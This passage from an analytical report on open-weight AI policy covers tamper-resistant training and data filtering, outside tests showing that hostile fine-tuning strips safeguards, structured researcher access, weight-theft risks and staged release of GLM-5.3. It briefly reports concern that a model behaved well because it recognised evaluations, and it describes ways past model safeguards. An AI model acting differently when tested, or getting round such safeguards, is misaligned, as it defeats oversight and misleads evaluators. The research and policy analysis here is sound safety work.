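Suppose λ₁ is 4, and one version of a model has an H of 0.2 after attacks and an R of 1.0. Its total is 4 × 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.8. A second version has an H of 0.5 and an R of 0.6, for a total of 4 × 0.5 + 0.6 = 2.6. Training would favour the first version because its total is lower, even though it is worse at ordinary tasks. A larger λ₁ gives more protection but allows more damage to performance on those tasks.

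The choice of H mattered. The obvious choice, making the attacker's predictions of dangerous text as wrong as possible, taught the model to spoil only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues got better results by training the model so that, after an attack, its predictions would be spread evenly over all possible tokens, which leaves the attacker making little progress at any step.

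TAR was tested on Llama 3 8B with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The scores below are percentages of multiple-choice questions answered correctly, and guessing gives 25%. "General knowledge" covers subjects unrelated to the one removed.

| Subject removed | No safeguard | Best other method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
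| Biological weapons | 70.5 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical weapons | 47.8 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cyberattacks | 46.4 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR resisted the attacks far better than anything else in the comparison, but it lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. The cyber result only covers answering questions about hacking, which is much easier than carrying out an attack. TAR helped only slightly when it was used to protect refusals instead of removing knowledge. Jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

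### What happened in outside tests

Other researchers soon found that TAR's protection against 1,000-step attacks depended on the order of the attacker's examples, which an attacker can shuffle before trying again. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a software fault that had limited their test attacks to orders the model had already seen in training. After they fixed the fault, the protection held reliably for 500 steps and became unpredictable after that.

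Later tests found the same weakness across the field. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a November 2025 talk, Casper estimated that the best methods applied after pretraining resist a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, or perhaps a couple of hundred. Casper and colleagues (2026) give a slightly higher estimate of several hundred, but note that the inventors of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples restored unlearned knowledge.

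Inventors probably report better figures for their safeguards than outsiders do because a team that trains a model against one set of attacks tends to test it against similar ones, while outsiders are free to try something different. O'Brien and colleagues also chose the attacks on their own filtered models, and they acknowledge that other attacks would probably extract more. Their figure of 10,000 steps therefore isn't directly comparable with the few hundred that other methods survived in outside tests, although filtering also did much better than circuit breaking when the same team attacked both.

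In TamperBench, the most systematic outside test of refusal safeguards, Hossain and colleagues found that the published TAR model scored 0.76 for harmfulness under the worst attack, compared with 0.88 for ordinary Llama 3 8B. Even before any attack, the TAR model scored about 0.18 on a general knowledge test, where the ordinary model scored 0.45. Some of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from incorrect answers.

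The team also applied seven defences to three ordinary models, producing 21 new protected versions. Two defences reduced the Llama models' knowledge scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, but the models were still highly harmful after tampering. Four others barely changed how harmful the Llama and Qwen chat models became. TAR lowered one model's average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two.

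The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful examples. Tuning a method called Booster for this attack reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but a Llama model's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Such a safeguard might help a company whose training data accidentally includes some harmful text, but it would not stop someone who wants to remove it, because stronger fine-tuning still raised every version's harmfulness to at least 0.82.

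Hossain and colleagues did not test filtering, so no comparable test of Deep Ignorance exists. Attacks on its published models by people who had no part in building them would be useful.

### What the safeguards cost alignment research

For most alignment research, a filtered model should work as well as an unfiltered one. A team training a model to lie about its instructions, or to favour one company's products, doesn't need the original training data to cover how to modify a virus. Researchers can still train a filtered model on new data, and read and steer its activations as usual.

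The measurements so far only partly support this. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models to chat and to answer multiple-choice questions, and found no large loss outside medicine and no more than a slight loss in biology. O'Brien and colleagues showed that harmless fine-tuning doesn't restore the missing knowledge, but their models had no chat training. Neither team built a model organism on a filtered model and checked whether it behaved like one built on an unfiltered model. That experiment would take fairly few resources, because the Deep Ignorance models are public.

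One result suggests that filtering training data too coarsely could make later training harder. Rathi and Radford tried to teach their models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with only individual tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. But filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a researcher could not easily train them to treat two filtered subjects differently.

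The breadth of the filter also affects which research remains possible. Several teams studying emergent misalignment fine-tuned models on bad medical advice. A model that had never learned any medicine would suit this work poorly because it couldn't tell bad advice from good. A filter aimed at biological weapons would leave most medical knowledge in place, but O'Brien and colleagues' stronger version also deleted many harmless documents, and standard tests may not reveal everything that was lost. Research on dangerous knowledge would be affected most. Testing whether a model will hide its knowledge of virology, for example, requires a model that has some. Researchers can often use a harmless subject instead, much as WMDP's questions stand in for weapons knowledge.

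Filtering can also help research. The Bonn team couldn't afford to train one model with villainous web documents and another without them. O'Brien and colleagues have done this for biology and released the models, so interpretability researchers can compare a model that never learned a subject with one that learned it and then had it suppressed. The comparison might show why unlearning is so shallow and how to improve it.

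Tamper-resistant training puts more of the research at risk because it works by interfering with fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning by training two of their protected models on economics texts. The model with biological weapons knowledge removed rose from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its score on the weapons questions rose from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemical weapons version gained 4.2 points in economics and recovered no weapons knowledge. These models can therefore still learn an unrelated subject, although two runs on one subject are weak evidence.

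Problems arise when the fine-tuning data overlaps with the protected subject. When TAR blocked an attack, the model's other abilities also collapsed, and Tamirisa and colleagues warn that ordinary users must keep material on that subject out of their training data or risk getting a poor model. That outcome is acceptable for an attacker, but a researcher who fine-tunes on medical records could damage the model by accident and mistake the damage for a research finding.

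Protecting refusals in this way conflicts more directly with alignment research. During training, the simulated attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful answers, and the method rewards the model for preferring to refuse afterwards. Researchers who study emergent misalignment also fine-tune models on harmful answers, and those who build model organisms often do something similar. If the training worked perfectly, it would prevent their experiments on that model along with the misuse, because it resists this kind of fine-tuning regardless of who does it.

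At present it works too poorly to prevent either, and the damage to general ability is the larger problem. A model that has lost more than half of its score on a knowledge test is a bad substitute for the capable systems alignment researchers want to understand, even if they can still retrain it. A developer who wants to support this research while limiting biological misuse would do better to filter narrowly, describe publicly, in general terms, what the filter removed, and leave the rest of the model open to change. The few researchers who need the missing knowledge would then have to get an unfiltered version some other way.

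## Can outsiders get deep access without a public release?

A company can let selected researchers read a closed model's activations, or retrain it, without publishing the weights. This is called structured access, and it comes with conditions and usually takes place on the company's own machines. Alignment researchers could study the strongest models while the company kept its filters, its records and its ability to withdraw the model. How far this can replace open weights depends on which researchers companies admit and what they let them do.

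### From chat window to download

A company can give outside testers much more than its public API without revealing a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several things testers could be given, such as the model before its release, a version without refusal training, the full text of its reasoning, or a way to switch off the filters. This is still black-box access, because the testers see only text.

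The next level, which Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access, lets researchers fine-tune the model on their own data and see token scores and some activations. White-box access also lets them change the activations and choose the loss function, which is the quantity that training minimizes. Some safety work, such as tamper-resistant training with TAR, requires a custom loss function, so researchers can't do it through a fine-tuning service that accepts only example conversations.

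A company could provide white-box access through a research API that runs researchers' experiments on the company's servers and returns the results. Alternatively, researchers could go to a secure facility and work in what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a clean room, a physically or digitally isolated environment for handling sensitive information.

The company could also lend the weights under a contract that forbids passing them on. Borrowers could do almost everything that a public release allows, but the company would depend on every borrower's honesty and computer security. Meta tried something similar in February 2023, when it gave the weights of the first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download.

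### Which research needs which access

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) aimed to find the least access that each kind of safety research needs. They reviewed published papers, interviewed AI researchers, and sorted access into five categories: sampling answers, fine-tuning, inspecting the internals, modifying the internals, and information about the model, such as its training data.

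Researchers who test what a model can do, or how safely it behaves, mostly needed to sample answers, preferably after fine-tuning the model for the purpose. Interpretability researchers often needed to both inspect and modify the internals. Those who wanted to know why a model had an ability were often stuck because they knew too little about its design or training. Combined with more recent alignment experiments, these findings suggest roughly the following:

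| Question | What researchers need | Least open arrangement that could work |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model misbehave in a test? | Many answers, ideally from a version without safeguards too | API with extra permissions |
| Does training on one flaw cause others? | Fine-tuning on their own data, plus controls | Fine-tuning service |
| What inside the model causes the behaviour? | Reading and changing activations | Research API or secure facility |
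| Where did the behaviour come from? | Training data and copies saved during training | Confidential access to both |

Some of the researchers interviewed had dropped projects, including work on behaviour that only the most capable systems show, because they couldn't get a suitable model. Bucknall and Trager therefore recommended that companies build research APIs with token scores, flexible fine-tuning, more information about each model, continued access to older versions, and families of models that differ in one respect, such as size.

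Bucknall and Trager's list of core features does not include reading or changing activations. In 2023 their interviewees disagreed about whether interpretability would ever produce reliable tests, and Bucknall and Trager said only that access to internals might become more important if it did. The case for that access is stronger now. For instance, Boppana and colleagues' probes detected R1's answer long before a monitor could find it in the written reasoning. A research API built to the 2023 list would not have allowed that experiment.

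Access without a public release might still have helped with audits. The best tools in AuditBench needed only control over the conversation's format and the first words of the model's answer. A company could give researchers that control with little risk to its weights.

### What closed developers offered in 2025 and 2026

Outside evaluators get some of the earliest access to models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic let the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo, a research group that tests models for deception, examine it. Charnock and colleagues report that the two groups had a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

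Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Apollo was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised them as tests. Probes of internal activations have detected such recognition in open-weight models even when the answers did not reveal it. Evaluators who see only text have to guess whether a model recognised a test, and those given only a week have little time to design a better one.

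Companies have begun to give outside evaluators somewhat more access. Charnock and colleagues note that some recent evaluators had more time and could read a model's reasoning. OpenAI also confirmed to METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This confirmation is useful, but METR had to rely on OpenAI's word.

Security specialists can get models with fewer safeguards. According to Baptista and Chen, Anthropic's Mythos is a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, and only vetted organisations can use it. Anthropic gave defenders access to an earlier version through Project Glasswing, which Fasano and colleagues say was meant to put them ahead of attackers. The main published result is the number of flaws those defenders found. Schemes like this one and OpenAI's trusted access programme help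 people use a model for security work, which is different from finding out why the model misbehaves.

Fine-tuning services, such as the one Betley's team used, are open to far more people, but customers can't look inside the models they train. Government institutes publish results that few others could obtain, but these measure what models can do without explaining how they do it. For example, AISI has compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models, drawing on tests it has run since 2023.

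Closed developers offer outsiders almost nothing for interpretability research. No leading closed developer sells an API that returns a model's activations or lets customers change them. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes black-box access as typical of most third-party evaluations. To find more innovative practices for their list, Charnock and colleagues turned to research on open-weight models. A company may have privately given particular researchers deeper access, but anyone without such an arrangement has to study an open model.

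The technology for a research API already exists in NDIF, the service Luikham used to steer Llama. A closed developer could run similar software on its own servers, but it would have to adapt the software to its models and secure the system much more carefully. NDIF has little reason to worry about someone stealing weights that Meta has already published.

For many researchers, such a service would be more practical than a download. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight high-end graphics chips, which cost about $200,000 in total. Running it at full precision takes more than $300,000 worth of chips. The servers cost extra. A hosted service could spread these costs over many users.

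### Who is admitted, and who can check the results

A company that decides who may study its model can turn away likely critics. It can also unintentionally influence the researchers it admits, since those who hope to study its next model have a reason to soften their criticism of this one. Bucknall and Trager would give the more sensitive features only to researchers who are trusted enough and whose projects are relevant enough, so someone would still have to decide who qualifies.

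Charnock and colleagues point out that companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the companies think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This is a fair reply to the charge that companies only want to avoid scrutiny. It is less reassuring about whether the assessors are independent, because a company can shorten or cancel a voluntary programme when the results become inconvenient.

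The European code of practice requires the companies that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but doesn't define this in detail. It refers to best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each. In their reading, black-box access with minimal information meets best practice, and only the more innovative processes involve white-box access. If regulators agreed, a company could comply without giving evaluators access to its model's activations.

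Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators such as national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, control access through three tiers. Models for learning could have open weights. More capable models for research and development would require registration and, at the upper end, identity checks and monitoring. Vetted organisations could use the most capable models, with their access recorded and revocable, but nobody could download them. A model would go in the highest tier indicated by any of four measures: its capability, how independently it acts, how serious the consequences could be where people use it, and its purpose and safety record.

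A regulator could give access to a critic whom the company would have refused, but that alone would not give alignment researchers what they need. Toh and Jain's proposal places alignment research in the middle tier, below the frontier, and gives auditors and vetted organisations structured access to models in the top tier. An independent researcher such as Chopra might be no more likely to pass a government's vetting than a company's. The proposal also assumes that regulators can keep the weights of the most capable models off the internet in every country that produces them.

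Structured access also makes results harder to check. Bucknall and Trager recommend keeping old versions available, which would let anyone the company admits repeat an experiment after a newer model comes out. A research API could also host the model organisms that its users train, so that one team could build a flawed model and another could audit it without either holding the weights. An outsider who doubted the result would still need the company's permission to repeat the experiment, whereas anyone can download the AuditBench models.

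How many outsiders a company can admit depends partly on its staff. Someone has to screen applicants, set up accounts and watch for leaks, and Charnock and colleagues note that a company may have few employees who know how to do this. They suggest agreeing on standard terms, to avoid negotiating each evaluation from scratch, and appointing one person to deal with the evaluators. This would help with a few dozen organisations, but to admit hundreds of academics and hobbyists, a company would need a research API that mostly runs without staff.

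### The risk of theft

Developers also worry that deeper access would help people steal a model or its secrets. Even token scores reveal something about the model. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of only four tokens and its last layer has two activations. The program multiplies each activation by its own fixed column of four numbers, then adds the results to get the token scores. If the columns are (1, 0, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 3), a prompt that produces activations of 2 and 1 gets the scores (2, 1, 5, 5), and one that produces activations of 1 and 1 gets (1, 1, 3, 4). A third prompt with activations of 3 and 2 gets (3, 2, 8, 9), which is the sum of the first two lists.

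Every later list will be some mixture of the first two, so someone who sees only the scores can work out that the layer has two activations. The same method works when there are thousands. Competitors might want to know a layer's width, but they couldn't copy the model from it.

A user who could change activations could learn much more. If they set the activations entering a matrix to a 1 followed by zeros, they could read the matrix's first column from the output. Moving the 1 along would reveal the other columns one at a time. Real layers contain further steps that complicate this, but Charnock and colleagues accept that white-box access might let an outsider recover some of a model's weights. Interpretability researchers need to both read and change activations, so a company can't remove this risk by withholding one of the two permissions without hindering their work.

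A company can limit how much data leaves its servers. Suppose a team records 2,000 runs, as Li and colleagues did, and needs 10,000 numbers from each. That makes 20 million numbers, while a model with a trillion weights contains 50,000 times as many. The company could allow the study and still notice an attempt to copy the model long before the copy was complete.

This wouldn't work for every kind of research. Google DeepMind stored far more data to build Gemma Scope 2 than the Gemma models take up. Outsiders who wanted to train sparse autoencoders on a closed model would have to train them inside the company's systems and take away only the finished autoencoders, or persuade the company to do the training.

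Evaluators could cause harm without stealing any weights. They could use a model version that doesn't refuse requests to plan a cyberattack, leak a way around the filters, or carry one company's methods to another if they work for both. Charnock and colleagues recommend precautions that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person's role requires, activity logs, background checks and confidentiality agreements. Banks and drug regulators let outsiders inspect sensitive material under similar rules, so AI companies could probably do the same.

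More ambitious technical remedies include secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer in which a program can run on data that its users can't read. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a fact about its model, such as its score on a test, without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues think these tools must become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large computations. Enclaves also still require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

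The risk of theft matters much less when a developer plans to publish the weights anyway. A leak then makes them public a few days or weeks early, so the developer loses only the protection it hoped to gain from waiting.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a developer widens access step by step before publishing the weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Casper and colleagues recommend this because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its plans. One step can be a fine-tuning service. If the developer doesn't restrict the training data, people who want to remove the safeguards have little reason to disguise what they are doing. The developer can then learn what they are likely to do with the public version, although patient attackers could wait for the weights.

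A developer could also publish only some of a model's layers and keep the rest on its own servers. The user's machine would run the public layers and send the activations to the server, which would run the private layers and return their output. Researchers could read and steer the public part freely. But the two machines have to communicate for every token, which is slow, and attackers may be able to rebuild the missing layers. This is easy in small models when the private part is small. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how many layers of a large model a developer would have to keep private.

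A developer could also publish encrypted weights that a computer can run without decrypting them. Existing tools can handle only models with tens of millions of weights, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2 has. Tying a model to particular secure hardware might work for larger models, but Casper and colleagues expect it to be useful only in niche cases.

For now, staged release in practice means a delay during which selected partners can use the model. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights and gave a small group of security partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

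Z.ai wrote in its model card that the model's hacking ability had developed faster than expected as the company extended later training. It wanted time to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards, and it planned to keep the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Z.ai can enforce that restriction on its own service but not in a downloaded copy. It partly accepted this, acknowledging that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model after the release, Axios reported.

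Z.ai justified publishing the weights anyway by arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and that a few closed providers should not control them. It was already offering some of that help without public weights through OpenVuln, the code-scanning service that *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) describes, and it could refuse suspicious customers there.

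KIberblick's *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026) reports that the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August. KIberblick also says that the licence was not MIT, contrary to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai's page on Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions made by other people. The download count doesn't measure the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the files many times.

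The delay lasted ten business days, half the time the European code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Such a short period makes mistakes likely. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first found GLM-5.3 almost harmless because of three settings in its testing software, and a partner short of time might have accepted that result.

The most detailed outside assessments came after the release. CAISI published its findings on 17 September, 20 days after the weights came out, and Fasano and colleagues published theirs for Anthropic on 29 September. Z.ai could not use these results to improve the copies people had already downloaded. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques often got past the safeguards, which suggests that two weeks of strengthening had achieved little, although this finding comes from a competitor.

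According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of immediate harm, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and attacks are hard to trace to a model.

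The staged release did less for alignment research than it could have. Z.ai gave early access to security partners, and the accounts of the scheme don't mention anyone studying the model's internals. Giving a few interpretability teams early access to the weights would have added little risk, because a leak on 20 August would have brought the release forward by only eight days. The teams could have compared GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2, which has the same base model and whose weights were already public, to look for what the later training changed as the model became much better at hacking.

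## How should a release decision weigh research against misuse?

Z.ai decided for itself how long to hold back GLM-5.3, who could test it in the meantime and when to publish the weights. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that developers make such decisions on their own judgement, without a shared standard. A better decision would start by estimating how much the release would help attackers and researchers. Both estimates will be uncertain, and the developer can't reverse a release if they turn out to be wrong.

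### The marginal-risk method

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for estimating marginal risk that many later analyses draw on. They adapted it from threat modelling in computer security. It has six steps:

1. Identify the threat. Say who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because writing malware and finding software flaws need separate answers.
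2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm of this kind that would happen without open models.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters against fraudulent email.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the existing risk or get past the existing defences.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against whatever is new, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

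Kapoor and colleagues tried the method on two kinds of misuse:

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states | Individuals or online groups, targeting people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long used automated search tools | Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
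| Existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws | Websites take down known images |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can make images of a specific person; several real incidents |
| Ease of defence | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread |
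| Main assumption | Defenders will keep better access to the best tools | People will go on misusing the models already released |
| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

The conclusion about software flaws dates from February 2024. Documented attacks with open models are still rare. But GLM-5.3 gave attackers and defenders the same strong tool, so an analyst can no longer assume that defenders will have better tools.

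Many misuse studies don't compare open models with anything else. Stanford HAI describes an MIT study that tested what people could learn about biological weapons from language models, but not what they could find on the internet. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. The models in those tests are now more than two years old, so the results offer little reassurance about current models, but the criticism of the MIT study still holds. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven misuse studies and judged the risk analysis incomplete in six, though they note that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong.

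Developers should also describe the attacker in more detail than most do now. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that they specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing begins. These details matter because a model that is useless to a beginner with a free weekend may greatly help a funded group that has a year.

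### What a release adds for research

Kapoor and colleagues warn that their method can't settle a release decision. It has no way to weigh benefits against risks, it leaves out what is lost by not releasing a model, and it covers only risks that someone has already identified. A developer can partly fill the first two gaps by applying the same test to benefits as to risks. Open weights in general have made a great deal of alignment research possible, but the developer is deciding about one model, so it needs to identify the experiments this model would allow that researchers can't already do.

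The research case for releasing DeepSeek-R1 was strong in January 2025, because outsiders had no comparable reasoning model whose activations they could read. The case would be much weaker today for a model that only matched Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most alignment teams work on much smaller, older models, so another model with a trillion weights would change little for them. A new model would add more if it did something no open model had done before, or if it came with its training data and checkpoints.

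A developer should judge how much a release would add to research by comparing it with the access researchers actually have. Structured access could remove much of the need for a release, but it counts as a substitute only if the developer is prepared to provide it.

Research value and misuse risk tend to rise together, since a model far ahead of other open ones gives researchers more to study and attackers more to exploit, but they don't have to. If a developer publishes the checkpoints and training data of a model whose weights are already public, researchers get what the Bonn team lacked, and attackers usually gain little. A developer can also release a model that reasons well but never learned much virology.

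The decision should also weigh benefits other than alignment research. Kapoor and colleagues include competition, privacy for people who run a model on their own machines, and the freedom of people outside a few companies to decide how a model should behave. They also point out that when many products depend on one model, a flaw in it can affect them all. These benefits may justify a release that does nothing for alignment research, but then the developer shouldn't present it as a contribution to safety.

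### Ten small increases

The main criticism of judging releases by marginal risk is that each one can look harmless compared with the last while the total risk keeps growing. Suppose every new open model raises the risk of a serious attack by 5% compared with the one before. After ten releases, the risk is 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). If a regulator had capped the total increase from that starting point at 20%, the fourth release would have exceeded the cap (1.05⁴ ≈ 1.22).

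Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this criticism of OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss, which they say relied on "a moving target" and internal rules, without outside oversight. Zhang reports that on one of OpenAI's tests, which covered practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below the closed model o3, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. So on that test, gpt-oss added little to what was already available, which was close to expert level. Once gpt-oss was public, it became part of the baseline for the next developer. The criticism is a little harsh, because OpenAI had also compared gpt-oss with a fixed danger level in its own safety policy.

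The arithmetic is right only if every release adds something. If ten developers publish equally capable models, the last nine add almost nothing, and the total increase stays near 5%. Kapoor and colleagues also allow baselines other than the latest model, including hypothetical ones, so an analyst could compare every new model with the open models of January 2025. The criticism applies more to developers who choose a convenient baseline than to the method.

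Fixed capability thresholds are a stricter remedy. A developer commits in advance to strengthen a model's protections or withhold the model if it reaches a certain level of capability in biology or hacking. Zhang reports that nearly all published company safety policies include such thresholds for both fields. Millidge's conditions for changing his mind about open releases work in a similar way. Toh and Jain would have independent bodies set the thresholds, and they argue that open-weight safeguards should be judged by whether they survive hostile fine-tuning. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety.

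David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Mila institute, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that the available tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. According to Zhang, Anthropic acknowledged that month that even after extensive testing it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. Developers who must prove that a model is below the threshold may never be able to publish a capable one, but if they may publish until someone proves that it is above the threshold, the proof may come too late.

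Thresholds can also go out of date. If browsers become much harder to attack, a skill that was dangerous in 2026 may no longer be dangerous in 2028. And once several models above the threshold are public, withholding another achieves little. A reasonable compromise would be to use a fixed threshold to decide which models need outside testing and a written case for release, and to judge that case by marginal risk, measured against the same baseline for all developers.

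### Why waiting has value

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, but one who waits a year can still publish them then. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value whenever new information might change the decision. During that year, testers might discover a dangerous ability or fail to find one, software companies might fix the flaws the model can exploit, and someone might invent a better safeguard.

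Delaying a release also holds back research, because researchers without special access can't study the model's internals in the meantime, and the model becomes less interesting to study as newer ones appear. The delay is wasted if nobody learns anything from it. Most of the detailed outside tests of GLM-5.3 came after Z.ai's two-week delay had ended.

### A worked example

An imaginary developer wants to compare its options for a new model over three years. All the numbers are invented, and they measure research and harm on a single scale, which is a choice open to dispute.

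- Public weights allow alignment research worth 10 units a year. Structured access allows research worth 4.
- There is a 20% chance that the model is dangerous. If it is, public weights cause 40 units of extra harm a year. If it isn't, they cause none.
- A year of outside testing under structured access reveals the danger in three cases out of four. The developer then keeps the model closed and continues structured access.
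- Structured access causes no harm.

If the developer releases the model now, the research is worth 3 × 10 = 30. The expected harm is 0.2 × 3 × 40 = 24, so the net value is 6. Structured access for all three years gives 3 × 4 = 12.

If the developer waits a year, the first year's research is worth 4. There is a 15% chance (0.2 × 0.75) that the tests reveal a danger, in which case the next two years of structured access add 8. Otherwise the developer publishes, and the next two years add 20. Expected research is 4 + 0.15 × 8 + 0.85 × 20 = 22.2. The 85% chance of publishing includes a 5% chance that the model is dangerous and the tests missed it, which would cause 80 units of harm over two years, or 4 on average. Subtracting this harm leaves 18.2, so waiting is better.

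Changing one assumption at a time gives different winners:

| Assumption | Release now | Release after a year | Structured access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 6.0 | 18.2 | 12.0 |
| Chance of danger is 5% | 24.0 | 22.6 | 12.0 |
| Testing reveals nothing | 6.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| A rival publishes an equal model today | 6.6 | 6.0 | 3.0 |

With the other numbers unchanged, immediate release is best if the chance of danger is below about 7%, and permanent structured access is best if it is above about 41%. No one can measure that chance well, and a developer who finds anything from 2% to 20% plausible can't tell whether releasing or waiting is better. But releasing a dangerous model immediately is 85 units worse than waiting, while waiting to release a harmless one is only 6 units worse than releasing it immediately.

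The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If the chance of danger stays at 5% but the harm is ten times as large, the score for immediate release falls from 24 to −30, while waiting still scores about 14. Someone who worries mainly about engineered viruses probably assumes numbers like these, while someone who thinks mainly of browser flaws may assume something closer to the original, smaller harm. They could therefore disagree about releasing a model even if they agree on every fact about its research value.

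If testing during a delay reveals nothing, the developer publishes the same dangerous model a year later, and permanent structured access would be the better choice. A developer who announces a delay should therefore be able to say what it hopes to learn and what result would make it cancel the release.

### If a rival will publish anyway

The last row of the table, where a rival has released a capable model, is a version of Ion Stoica's argument that restraint achieves little when such models are available elsewhere. Researchers and attackers can both use the rival's model, so the developer's own weights add only 3 units of research a year, structured access adds 1, and the extra harm from a dangerous model falls from 40 units a year to 4. Immediate release now comes out slightly ahead, but its research benefit has fallen from 30 units to 9, so the rival's release weakens the case for publishing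 as well as the case against it.

The argument also depends on when the rival publishes. If Anthropic had published the weights of the Claude models that GLM-5.2 later matched at hacking, attackers could have had the same abilities, without a provider's oversight, four to seven months earlier, going by AISI's measurements. A developer whose model is behind the best open model does not delay attackers in this way by withholding its weights.

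Developers also respond to each other. If each one publishes because it expects the others to, they may all release models they would have preferred to hold back. The evidence on whether one company's caution influences others is mixed. Baptista and Chen noticed that Z.ai's description of its staged release echoed the language of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. But Özcan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations. A shared threshold would give a cautious developer some assurance that it wasn't simply losing customers to a less cautious one.

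### Where people stand

The dispute became much more public in July 2026, after reports that American officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, led an open letter urging the US government not to restrict open weights. Google and OpenAI signed it after publication, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier lab that had declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

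A letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that defenders need models comparable to those that attackers use. It adds that closed models can also suffer breaches, misuse and failures that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Nvidia and its partners then founded the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, SpaceX and IBM (Tech Brew, *an open and not so shut debate*). Nvidia, which sells the chips that people need to run models themselves, accepts that people can misuse open models but told Axios that the risks "are not unique to open systems" (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection that a developer can't revoke or update published weights.

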